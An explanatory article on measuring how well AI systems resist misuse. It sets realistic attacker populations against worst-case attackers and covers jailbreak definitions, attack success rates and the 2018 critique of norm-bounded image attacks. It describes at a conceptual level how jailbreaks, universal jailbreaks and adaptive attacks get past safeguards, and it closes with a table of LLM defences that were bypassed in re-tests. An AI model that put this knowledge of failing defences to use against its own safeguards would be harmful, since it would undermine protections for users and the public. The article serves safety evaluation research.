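# Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers in measuring AI misuse robustness

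## What it means for an AI system to be robust to misuse

Robustness to misuse is the degree to which an AI system withholds help from people who want to do harm with it. The subject grew with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Millions of people use the same model, and a few of them want a scam letter, code for breaking into a network or instructions for a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add other safeguards, which some users try to get around. Researchers disagree about which attackers to test these defenses against. Some use the strongest attacker they can devise, while others want tests to resemble the attackers who exist. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued for realistic attackers in 2018, in a critique of research on tiny changes to images that fool AI systems.

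Which model is more robust can depend on the attacker and the kind of misuse, as two hypothetical examples show. The developer of the patched model collects and blocks every trick that circulates on internet forums. People who copy a trick almost never succeed, but an expert who builds a new one gets through within a day. The developer of the hardened model has put nearly all its effort into blocking help with biological weapons. Experts spend weeks on those requests and get nothing, but a teenager with a copied prompt gets a scam letter almost every time.

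Both profiles are plausible. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to do poorly because providers patch the exact attacks that circulate widely, so they kept the mechanisms and changed the wording. Expert testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to develop a method that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to the news site The Decoder. There is also a real example of the hardened model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher said the team took about five hours to break a model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful requests.

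The hardened profile requires two kinds of request. An expert can also paste in a copied prompt, so the expert does at least as well as the copier on any single request.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and threat models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse, applies a transformation T, such as a role-play story or an encoding, and sends T(P). The jailbreak works if the response M(T(P)) fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P, not with T(P), because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain; Timm and colleagues set the threshold at more than 75 per cent.

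Safeguards are measures meant to keep users from getting harmful help from an AI system. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts them by function into system safeguards, which keep people with access from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards, which keep threat actors from using the system, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards working as new jailbreaks appear. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, starting with refusals learned in training, followed by system-level classifiers and then offline detection and disruption of threats.

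A test may cover one layer or all of them, and the results can look very different. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent. OpenAI gives these figures as evidence about the model layer. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly combined jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts on GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the attacks were different, and getting an answer to one request is much easier than getting answers to three quarters of a domain.

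A bare "59 per cent" lacks a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on their work with a widely deployed product and described threat modelling as thinking through who might want to abuse a system, with what capabilities and by what route, and how large the overall risk is. Published threat models for jailbreaks vary a good deal. In Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, the attacker sends a single text prompt and sees the reply, but cannot look inside the model or send a second message. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' survey may keep adapting the prompt, and in one version has the model's full parameters, but may not retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer.

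A maximal adversary is the strongest attacker that a given threat model allows. For Maple and colleagues, that is an attacker who gets one attempt. An attacker population is the people and groups who try to misuse a system, together with how many there are of each kind and how often they try.

In misuse, the attacker is the user, which distinguishes it from accidental failure and prompt injection. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer, deals with accidental failure, in which a well-meaning user gives an ambiguous instruction and the agent may destroy data. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system reads, and the user is the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for accidental destruction of data, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*,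 also separates third-party attacks from jailbreaking. The distinction matters for measurement because an accident has no attacker whose skill a tester could vary, and account bans don't stop a third party who has no account.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which a judge (a person or, more often, another model) rates the attack as successful. Maple and colleagues tested eight openly available models on 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first without and then with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent with the jailbreaks, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with them than without. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse because a prompt looks like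 a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, which would make it robust in the same way as the patched model.

The 18.65 per cent is an average over a test set in which the designers included the same number of prompts for each kind of harm. This weighting isn't based on a count of real attackers, so the figure doesn't represent the attackers who exist. It also doesn't represent the strongest possible attacker, because the attacks are known ones.

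A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that most published rates count requests, and that a request may count as a success if any one of many attempts works. The paper re-examines a comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first method had drawn 392 responses for each request and kept the most promising, while the second had drawn one. The researchers then gave the model Llama 2 7B Chat undisguised harmful requests, fifty times each, at a very random setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88 per cent, with a similar number of attempts and a slightly different judge.

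If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that when p is 1 per cent, this chance is about 60 per cent after 90 tries and 98 per cent after 400. A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly reports a success for 1 per cent of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 90 harmless answers is also about 60 per cent.

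Judges also differ in what they look for. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes standards ranging from non-refusal, where the answer may be wrong, to correct and complete instructions that someone could carry out. Even when the standard is fixed, a judge's errors can distort the results differently for different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on exactly half of all requests, but a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each can still report failure rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other.

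### Three definitions of robustness

Let A be the set of attackers under consideration, and let s(a) be the probability that an attacker a in A achieves their goal at least once over all their attempts. The definitions below measure weakness, so a lower number means a more robust system.

**Worst case:** max s(a), over all a in A. Only the most successful allowed attacker matters.

The **population-weighted** measure is Σ w(a) s(a), where w(a) is the share of attackers in the population who are like a, and s(a) is the chance that such an attacker succeeds. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is the chance that an attacker drawn at random from the population succeeds.

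**Expected harm** per attacker is Σ w(a) s(a) h(a), where h(a) is the average harm when attacker a succeeds. Multiplying this by the number of attackers gives the total expected harm.

The h(a) in the last formula is harm in the world. A harmful answer may never lead to such harm, because the person may do nothing with it, or try to use it and fail. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and says it has placed barriers along that chain. Maple and colleagues similarly reserve the word "risk" for likelihood combined with severity. Their benchmark measures how often attacks work, which is only one part of risk in that sense.

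The worst-case and average definitions both have precedents in research on image classifiers, where the set contained altered images instead of people. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) measures the probability that a classifier keeps its answer when random noise is added to an image. A classifier is robust in the worst case only if that probability is one, so one failure in a million counts the same as half a million. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a definition between the two that tolerates failure on a small share ρ of the disturbances, arguing that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events.

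That tolerance is awkward to apply to misuse, because the rare event a developer excuses might be an expert attacker. People also search for inputs that make a system fail, unlike random noise. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) assumes an adversary who picks freely among jailbreaks until one works. An ordinary attacker can do this with forty prompts from a forum. So s(a) already includes a small worst case, the best attack available to a, and averaging over attackers differs from averaging over prompts.

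If most attackers copy, the patched model does better than the hardened model on the population-weighted measure. On expected harm, the ranking depends on whether one success with a biological weapon outweighs a great many scam letters. With plausible numbers, the definitions can rank the same models in opposite orders. The worst case favours the hardened model if A contains only people who want biological weapons. If A also includes the scammers, the hardened model too has an attacker who succeeds almost every time, and the two models come out about level.

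### Which attackers to allow

Likewise, "maximal" in any worst-case claim means maximal within A, and someone chose what A includes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the worst case within a specified neighbourhood of an input. Without any such limit, no input should produce an undesired output. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) calls this "true" worst-case robustness, and most research does not test for it. An even broader definition could include an attacker who steals the model and trains the refusals out of it. Every model would presumably score close to 1 against this attacker, so the measure would no longer distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. AISI's principles do not cover protection against theft.

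A threat model can also limit the attacker's time. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so all of those systems fail if its experts have unlimited time. But the UK government says that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A worst-case measure reflects this improvement only if its threat model limits the attacker's time. Timm and colleagues limited the attacker's methods, excluding those that search repeatedly against the live target, and found no universal jailbreak in two of their four models. OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" for GPT-5.5, which can only reflect the worst of the attacks in its own evaluation.

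Those who prefer realistic attackers have the same work to do, because they need a source for the weights w(a). OpenAI gives two figures for harassment in the GPT-5.5 card. On prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, about 18 per cent of outputs broke its policy. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, it estimates that 0.056 per cent of turns would break the policy, before any safeguard outside the model. The second figure is a poor measure of realistic attackers because it averages over all users, most of whom presumably aren't attacking anything. The traffic also came from people using the previous model under the barriers of that time, so it excludes anyone who would turn up only once a working jailbreak was known.

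*Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) observes that the worst case is very sensitive to the removal of one extreme example, while the mean is sensitive to how the examples are drawn. With attackers, removing one gifted expert could lower the maximum from near 1 to near 0 while barely changing the average. Doubling the share of copiers would change the average but not the maximum. AISI accordingly recommends that a developer's claim about safeguards name the threat actors it covers and the assumptions it makes, and this advice applies whichever measure the developer uses.

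Robustness was easier to define in research on images, at least in theory, because a single numerical limit on the mathematical size of a change to a picture determined which changes were allowed. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* finds no comparable agreement on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model.

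## The argument against norm-bounded image perturbations

The numerical limit on changes to a picture came from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small changes to a picture's pixels could make a leading classifier mislabel a picture it had previously got right. People usually couldn't tell the two pictures apart. An input designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Over the next few years researchers wrote dozens of papers on defending classifiers against small changes, many of which described these changes as a security threat.

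Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which attackers these defences would stop, and could not find any. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to define the problem under criticism, and he recorded some disagreements with his co-authors in the paper itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research that claims to improve security should model attackers who could plausibly exist, with their real goals and options.
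2. Most papers on defences assume an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly.
3. No known attack on a real product forces the attacker to work this way, and attackers usually have easier options.
4. Defences against small changes don't stop large ones, and many of them make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.
5. So greater robustness to small changes has no clear connection with greater security.

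The criticism does not apply to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which started from real attackers, or to research that uses small perturbations to study how classifiers generalise.

### The standard rules

Many of the papers never stated what the attacker could do, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred a set of "standard rules" from the way well over fifty of them ran their tests. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y, picked at random from the same source as the ordinary test images. The attacker may add a change δ, a list of adjustments to the pixels, as long as its size stays below a limit ε. The usual attack searches for the change that does the most damage:

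δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and p determines how it is measured. With p = 2 it is straight-line distance, with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel, and with p = 0 it is the number of pixels that change. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on attacks against machine learning, gives a typical limit of 8 steps on a scale of 255 for the change to any pixel.

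The score is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ]

Here f gives the classifier's answer, 1(·) equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over images. Papers call this quantity "adversarial robustness", although a higher value means a weaker classifier. It uses the worst-case change to each image but averages the results over images, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee.

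Finding the worst change is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Researchers therefore use an approximate search, and when the search fails, the defence looks better than it is. By 2018, follow-up work had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their developers had reported. One sign of a bad test is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against an attacker who knows everything about the model than against one who knows nothing. Such a result must be wrong, because the better-informed attacker can always do whatever the other one does.

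They also doubt that a norm measures what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change under any of these norms because it alters so many pixels. Of two pictures at the same distance from an original, one can look almost identical to it and the other obviously damaged. Raising ε does not help, since a higher limit admits obvious changes along with subtle ones. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, compares this research to proving very thoroughly that a lost key is not under the streetlight.

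### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they are able to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
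| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pay-per-view pirate has to keep the match watchable but has no reason to hide changes to the video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a wide border around the picture. Pirates were already making visible changes like these in 2018, for instance by filming a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them has similar freedom, because the victim must stay recognisable but the picture need not match the original.

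A spammer has even more freedom than the pirate, who must get one particular match through the filter, because any message that carries the advertisement will do. Spammers have built images from scratch to get past filters, and in those cases there is no original image from which to measure a perturbation.

The right category can depend on details of the system. If no guards watch the entrance, the banned person can wear anything that fools the cameras, so the attacker is unconstrained. A hidden voice command in a television advertisement has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room and the voice assistant doesn't answer aloud.

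A threat model should also specify who moves first. If an attacker has to commit to a method, the defender can collect samples and train on them. The patched model benefits from this because people who copy a trick from a forum have committed to it. Gilmer and colleagues read the standard rules as requiring the defender to move first and prepare for every method within the size limit. In spam filtering, by contrast, the two sides keep responding to each other.

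### What an attacker would do instead

Papers on defences mentioned real dangers, though seldom at length. Gilmer and colleagues took the common examples and asked what a person with the attacker's goal would actually do in each.

The most common example was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. A subtle alteration takes skill and may stop working when the light or the viewing angle changes. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and people already do it. Self-driving cars also have to cope with signs the wind has blown down and crossings where the sign is missing. Their designers therefore need a car that stays safe when sign detection fails for any reason.

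An attack on a licence plate reader comes closer to requiring subtlety, because a driver might want a plate that a speed camera's software misreads but that looks normal to a police officer. However, people can review the camera's photographs, and a stranger who receives the ticket by mistake can challenge it. The driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud, all of which also defeat a human reviewer.

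Real attackers try to evade malware classifiers, but the rules don't describe how they work. Two papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts with a random malicious program and changes only a few of the features that the classifier measures. Malware writers control the entire program and consider the classifier's features only when this helps them. Sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues add that an imperfect malware classifier can still be useful if it measures features that are hard to change.

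Five researchers went through the examples they knew and found no product or service in which the attacker needed changes that nobody could see. They accept that subtlety can help, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who would prefer a subtle change and can't find one will use an obvious one. This evidence is limited because it covers only the examples they knew, and they describe their own analyses as sketches. One good counterexample would refute the claim that no such case exists, though it would not show that the case matters as much as spam.

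The examples also show that the standard rules limit the attacker in an important way. Researchers made the search for δ as powerful as they could and often gave the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier, but the rules don't let the attacker put a bag over the sign. In the worst-case definition, max s(a), the main problem is the choice of the set A rather than the use of a maximum. A developer could agree with Gilmer and colleagues about stop signs and still want to test against the strongest attacker in a better-chosen set.

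### Attacks that ignore the size limit

An attacker may not have to alter an image at all. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Every defence in the survey was vulnerable to this attack because each misclassified some ordinary test images.

How quickly an attacker can find a mistake by trying random unaltered pictures depends on the classifier's error rate. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced a defence that trains a classifier to produce similar internal scores for an image and its altered copy. The classifier correctly labelled 72 per cent of unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the chance of at least one mistake on five random pictures is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81 per cent. Many of those mistakes might be useless to an attacker. Kannan and colleagues follow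 earlier advice not to count confusions between, say, two similar breeds of dog as meaningful attacks.

Many defences make the test set attack easier because they increase the number of mistakes on ordinary images. Reducing those mistakes nearly to zero may not be enough. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that a powerful attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

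Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog, carried out something like a test set attack for fun. They tweeted pictures that had fooled the app, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. Modern Descartes concluded that developers should prepare for "an army of internet trolls" before they worry about a sophisticated adversary.

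Gilmer and colleagues also tested large changes that preserve an image's content. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the best defence then available for it, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Nobody had broken this defence under the standard rules, which for MNIST let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new attack ignored that limit but preserved the digit by changing only pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel (a value above 0.7). It reduced the defence's robustness to 0 per cent.

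An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still gave the right answer. It did not use the model's parameters, design or training data. The median number of queries before a mistake was six.

The authors call the 0 per cent result unsurprising, and it doesn't contradict anything Madry and colleagues had claimed. The background changes were so large that a norm limit wide enough to include them would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. A better defence under the standard rules was therefore unlikely to stop this attack. MNIST is only a rough stand-in for the authors' intended case, a filter that blocks intimate pictures on social media. An attacker can easily separate a digit from its blank background, but might have to mark out the background of a photograph by hand.

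As an alternative, Gilmer and colleagues propose choosing several families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations or added lines, keeping some out of training, and testing whether the classifier withstands those. They also praise an older study by Sculley and colleagues, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling telltale words and built a filter to handle the misspellings. Other tricks could still defeat the filter, but it dealt with an attack that was common at the time. Measures outside the classifier can help too. If a social media site bans people the first time it catches them, an attack that typically takes six tries becomes much less attractive.

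### How common attackers must be

A defence that costs some ordinary accuracy can still be worthwhile if there are enough attackers. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The undefended classifier has accuracy c₀ on ordinary inputs and a₀ on attackers' inputs, and the defended classifier has c₁ and a₁. Their overall accuracies are:

undefended: (1 − q)c₀ + q·a₀

defended: (1 − q)c₁ + q·a₁

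The defence is better when q(a₁ − a₀) > (1 − q)(c₀ − c₁). Write C for the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, c₀ − c₁, and G for the accuracy gained under attack, a₁ − a₀. The break-even share of attackers is then:

q* = C / (C + G)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot from Kannan and colleagues in which the break-even share for adversarial logit pairing is 7.1 per cent. In the published results, the classifier with logit pairing got 27.9 per cent of images right under attack and one with ordinary training got 0.7 per cent, so G is 27.2 percentage points. If the plot uses the same accuracies, C is about 2.08 points, because 2.08 / (2.08 + 27.2) = 0.071. The undefended classifier would then have got about 74.1 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with 72 per cent for the defended one.

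The plot includes a third classifier, which Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. It is more accurate than logit pairing on ordinary images and more accurate than the undefended classifier under attack, but it is never the best choice. The undefended classifier is best when the share of attackers is below 7.1 per cent, and logit pairing is best above that. The third classifier got only 3.9 per cent of images right under attack. Given the accuracies above, it would have needed to get more than about 73.8 per cent of ordinary images right to be the best choice at some share of attackers.

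All of this assumes that every mistake does the same harm. If a mistake on an attacker's input does r times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share becomes C / (C + rG). With the same accuracies, it drops to 0.76 per cent when r is 10 and to 0.08 per cent when r is 100. The share rises when mistakes on ordinary inputs do more harm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a spam filter does more harm by discarding an important email than by letting one piece of spam through. If r is one tenth, the break-even share is 43 per cent.

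The share q counts only attackers who keep to small changes. The calculation assumes the defence doesn't help against someone who puts a bag over the sign, and the loss of ordinary accuracy may make that person's task easier. If Gilmer and colleagues are right about how people attack real systems, q is close to zero and may fall below even a break-even share of 0.08 per cent. The result also depends on the attack used to measure G. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, soon reduced publicly released models with this defence to 0.6 per cent accuracy.

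### Replies

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what the test set attack proves. They argued that a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the size of that share is usually irrelevant to security. It matters more whether the mistakes are easy to find, whether the same input fools many models and whether the attack works repeatedly. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The resulting images take up no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended classifiers get them wrong, and an attacker knows exactly how to make them.

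He also thought that the usual test sets don't necessarily reflect the conditions in which people use a model. Designers should estimate how often an attacker is present, since "never" is too optimistic an assumption and "always" too pessimistic. The paper presents the plot with the 7.1 per cent figure as one way to do this.

Goodfellow seems right about volume. The pay-per-view pirate has to stream tonight's match, so a list of other videos that the filter gets wrong is no use, but a recipe that works on any video would be very useful. This doesn't justify the standard rules, though, because drawing random lines on a digit is also an easy, repeatable recipe and takes far less knowledge than the gradient method.

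Small changes can also be worth studying for reasons other than security. In a footnote, Goodfellow describes such work as useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and says it may later have implications for security. He and two colleagues first proposed the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini discusses a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He thinks it points to something fundamental about all machine learning models, though he doesn't consider it a real threat.

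Catherine Olsson made the distinction explicit in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). An unsolved research problem can be worth working on even if no attacker will ever exploit it, but a real-world threat model has to describe attackers who might actually appear. Olsson thought that machine learning experts were usually aware of the difference and that people in media and policy often missed it. Olsson may have overestimated the experts, since Gilmer and colleagues quote research papers that call small changes a major security concern for real applications.

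Work on the toy problem has not led to the broader solutions researchers hoped for. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly on the score and didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Eight years later, Rando and colleagues describe even the toy problem as largely unsolved. They use this history as a warning that a field that cannot solve an easily stated problem has reason to be modest about harder ones.

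Researchers kept using the norm limit after 2018. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) acknowledged other threat models but studied norm limits, which it described as well defined and widely used. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that the norm-limited problem is popular partly because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any particular application.

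Others removed the size limit and kept a very strong attacker. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) generated misleading images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest on the grounds that real attackers often don't have to keep to small modifications. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules. A defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. The attacker sees all the code and may submit any picture, as long as every human judge agrees on what it shows. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first defence to last 90 days wins half the prize money. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require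 the model to label 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly.

This contest addresses the complaint about the size limit, but its attacker is not very realistic. Few spammers have the complete code of the filter they want to beat, and most need to get more than one message through. The contest measures a worst case over a much larger set of images than the standard rules allow. Its organisers wanted models that never make a confident mistake, partly to prevent accidents that involve no attacker. The contest was due to start once entrants had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The project page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the warm-up as under way, and an entry from October 2018 scores from 2.5 to 98.8 per cent, depending on the test.

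### What carries over to jailbreaks

The objection to the size limit rarely applies to jailbreaks, because researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Rando and colleagues explain that image attacks needed a limit because the correct label depends on the picture. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, so researchers used the norm to keep changes too small to alter the correct label. Resistance to these small changes was necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. They add that a language model should withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

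In the taxonomy, a jailbreaker most resembles a spammer, who can use any wording that delivers the payload. The jailbreaker's payload is help they did not already have. A user can get harmful output by asking a model to repeat harmful text they just typed, but Rando and colleagues consider this attack trivial.

Looking for the attacker's easiest route also makes sense for jailbreaks. Before spending hours on a jailbreak, a person might find the same information elsewhere or try a model with weaker safeguards, much as an attacker might knock over the stop sign. The equivalent of the test set attack is to ask a harmful question plainly and repeatedly, which eventually worked for most requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Holding back some families of changes for testing is also useful for jailbreaks, since a developer may have trained a model on the public ones.

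The break-even calculation works for safeguards if refusals of harmless requests replace lost accuracy. Suppose a new safeguard refuses an extra 1 per cent of harmless requests and stops an extra 50 per cent of malicious ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the safeguard is worthwhile when more than about 2 per cent of requests are malicious. If only one request in 10,000 is malicious, it is worthwhile only if helping an attacker does at least about 200 times as much harm as turning away a harmless user. Most people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, but it is debatable for scam letters.

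Another of the 2018 complaints applies less to language models. The strongest attacks on image classifiers came from computer searches that few real attackers would run. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do. The strongest attacker in a jailbreak test is therefore often a person typing prompts, as a real attacker would, though probably with more skill and time than most. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. That is realistic when the developer has published the model's parameters, but it exaggerates the attacker's power when users can only send prompts.

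The evidence about attackers does not apply to chatbots at all. Gilmer and colleagues inferred what attackers would do largely by asking what would be easiest, which is obvious for a stop sign. For a chatbot, the easiest option depends on what the person wants, what they know and which other models they can use, so the weights w(a) have to come from data on the people who try to misuse it.

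## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Researchers can study the strongest attacker without believing that such a person exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, gives three common reasons for measuring robustness. The first is that people may attack the system. The second is to find out how badly it can behave by accident. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure, so it will almost always look the same as a system that never fails. A deliberate search for failures has a better chance of telling the two apart. The third is to compare machines with people. Changes that people hardly notice can reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that machines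 and people make decisions in different ways.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Researchers may want to know how it performs in the worst conditions an attacker could arrange, even if they expect nobody to try to crash it.

The security reason matters most here because misuse always involves an attacker. Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, accept much of the 2018 critique. They call norm limits a poor match for real threats, and in their checklist they ask anyone who claims to improve security to model a realistic adversary. Within the chosen threat model, however, they want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack. This is compatible with the 2018 objection to the standard rules because it concerns how hard the attacker tries.

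### When an attack fails

An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, so *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* treats a measured score as an upper limit on worst-case robustness. Better attacks can lower the score, and nobody knows in advance by how much.

Adversarial logit pairing, the defence with the 7.1 per cent break-even share, shows how large the error can be. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from the previous best of 1.5 per cent to 27.9 per cent. Their attacks ran for at most ten steps. Engstrom and colleagues kept the same size limit and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but allowed up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and the attacker got the wrong label they wanted for 98.6 per cent of pictures. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was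 0.1 per cent.

Engstrom and colleagues first noticed the problem when they ran the developers' test code with 100 steps instead of the default 20. The defence seems to have slowed the search without removing the mistakes. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased models. Strictly speaking, the new test therefore refutes the claim only for the released models.

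On the old figures, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2.08 percentage points and raised it under attack by 27.2 points. If the new figure also holds for the models behind the old one, the gain G becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 points. The defended classifier then does worse on both ordinary and attacked pictures, so no share of attackers would justify using it.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the undefended classifier's 0.7 per cent comes from the older, weaker attacks. Suppose the stronger attack reduces the undefended classifier to zero. Then G is 0.6 points, and the break-even share is:

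q* = 2.08 / (2.08 + 0.6) ≈ 0.78

Attackers would have to send more than three quarters of all pictures before the defence was worthwhile. If a mistake on an attacker's picture does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, that share falls to 3.4 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent on the old figures. The calculation accounts for how common attackers are, but a weak test can still make it badly wrong.

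Researchers who run many attacks but report only the most successful one can still underestimate the failure rate. If each of ten attacks fools a classifier on a different tenth of the pictures, the best attack succeeds on only 10 per cent of them, but someone who tries all ten will succeed on every picture. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, proposed finding the worst result for each picture before taking the average. With N attacks, the usual method can give a failure rate as low as 1/N when the true rate is 100 per cent. The same error can arise with jailbreaks, since a user whose first prompt fails can try another.

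### Re-testing defences for language models

The largest re-test of this kind for language models had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. These attacks got past most of the twelve defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them.

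| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95 per cent for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100 per cent |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90 per cent, except PIGuard at 71 |
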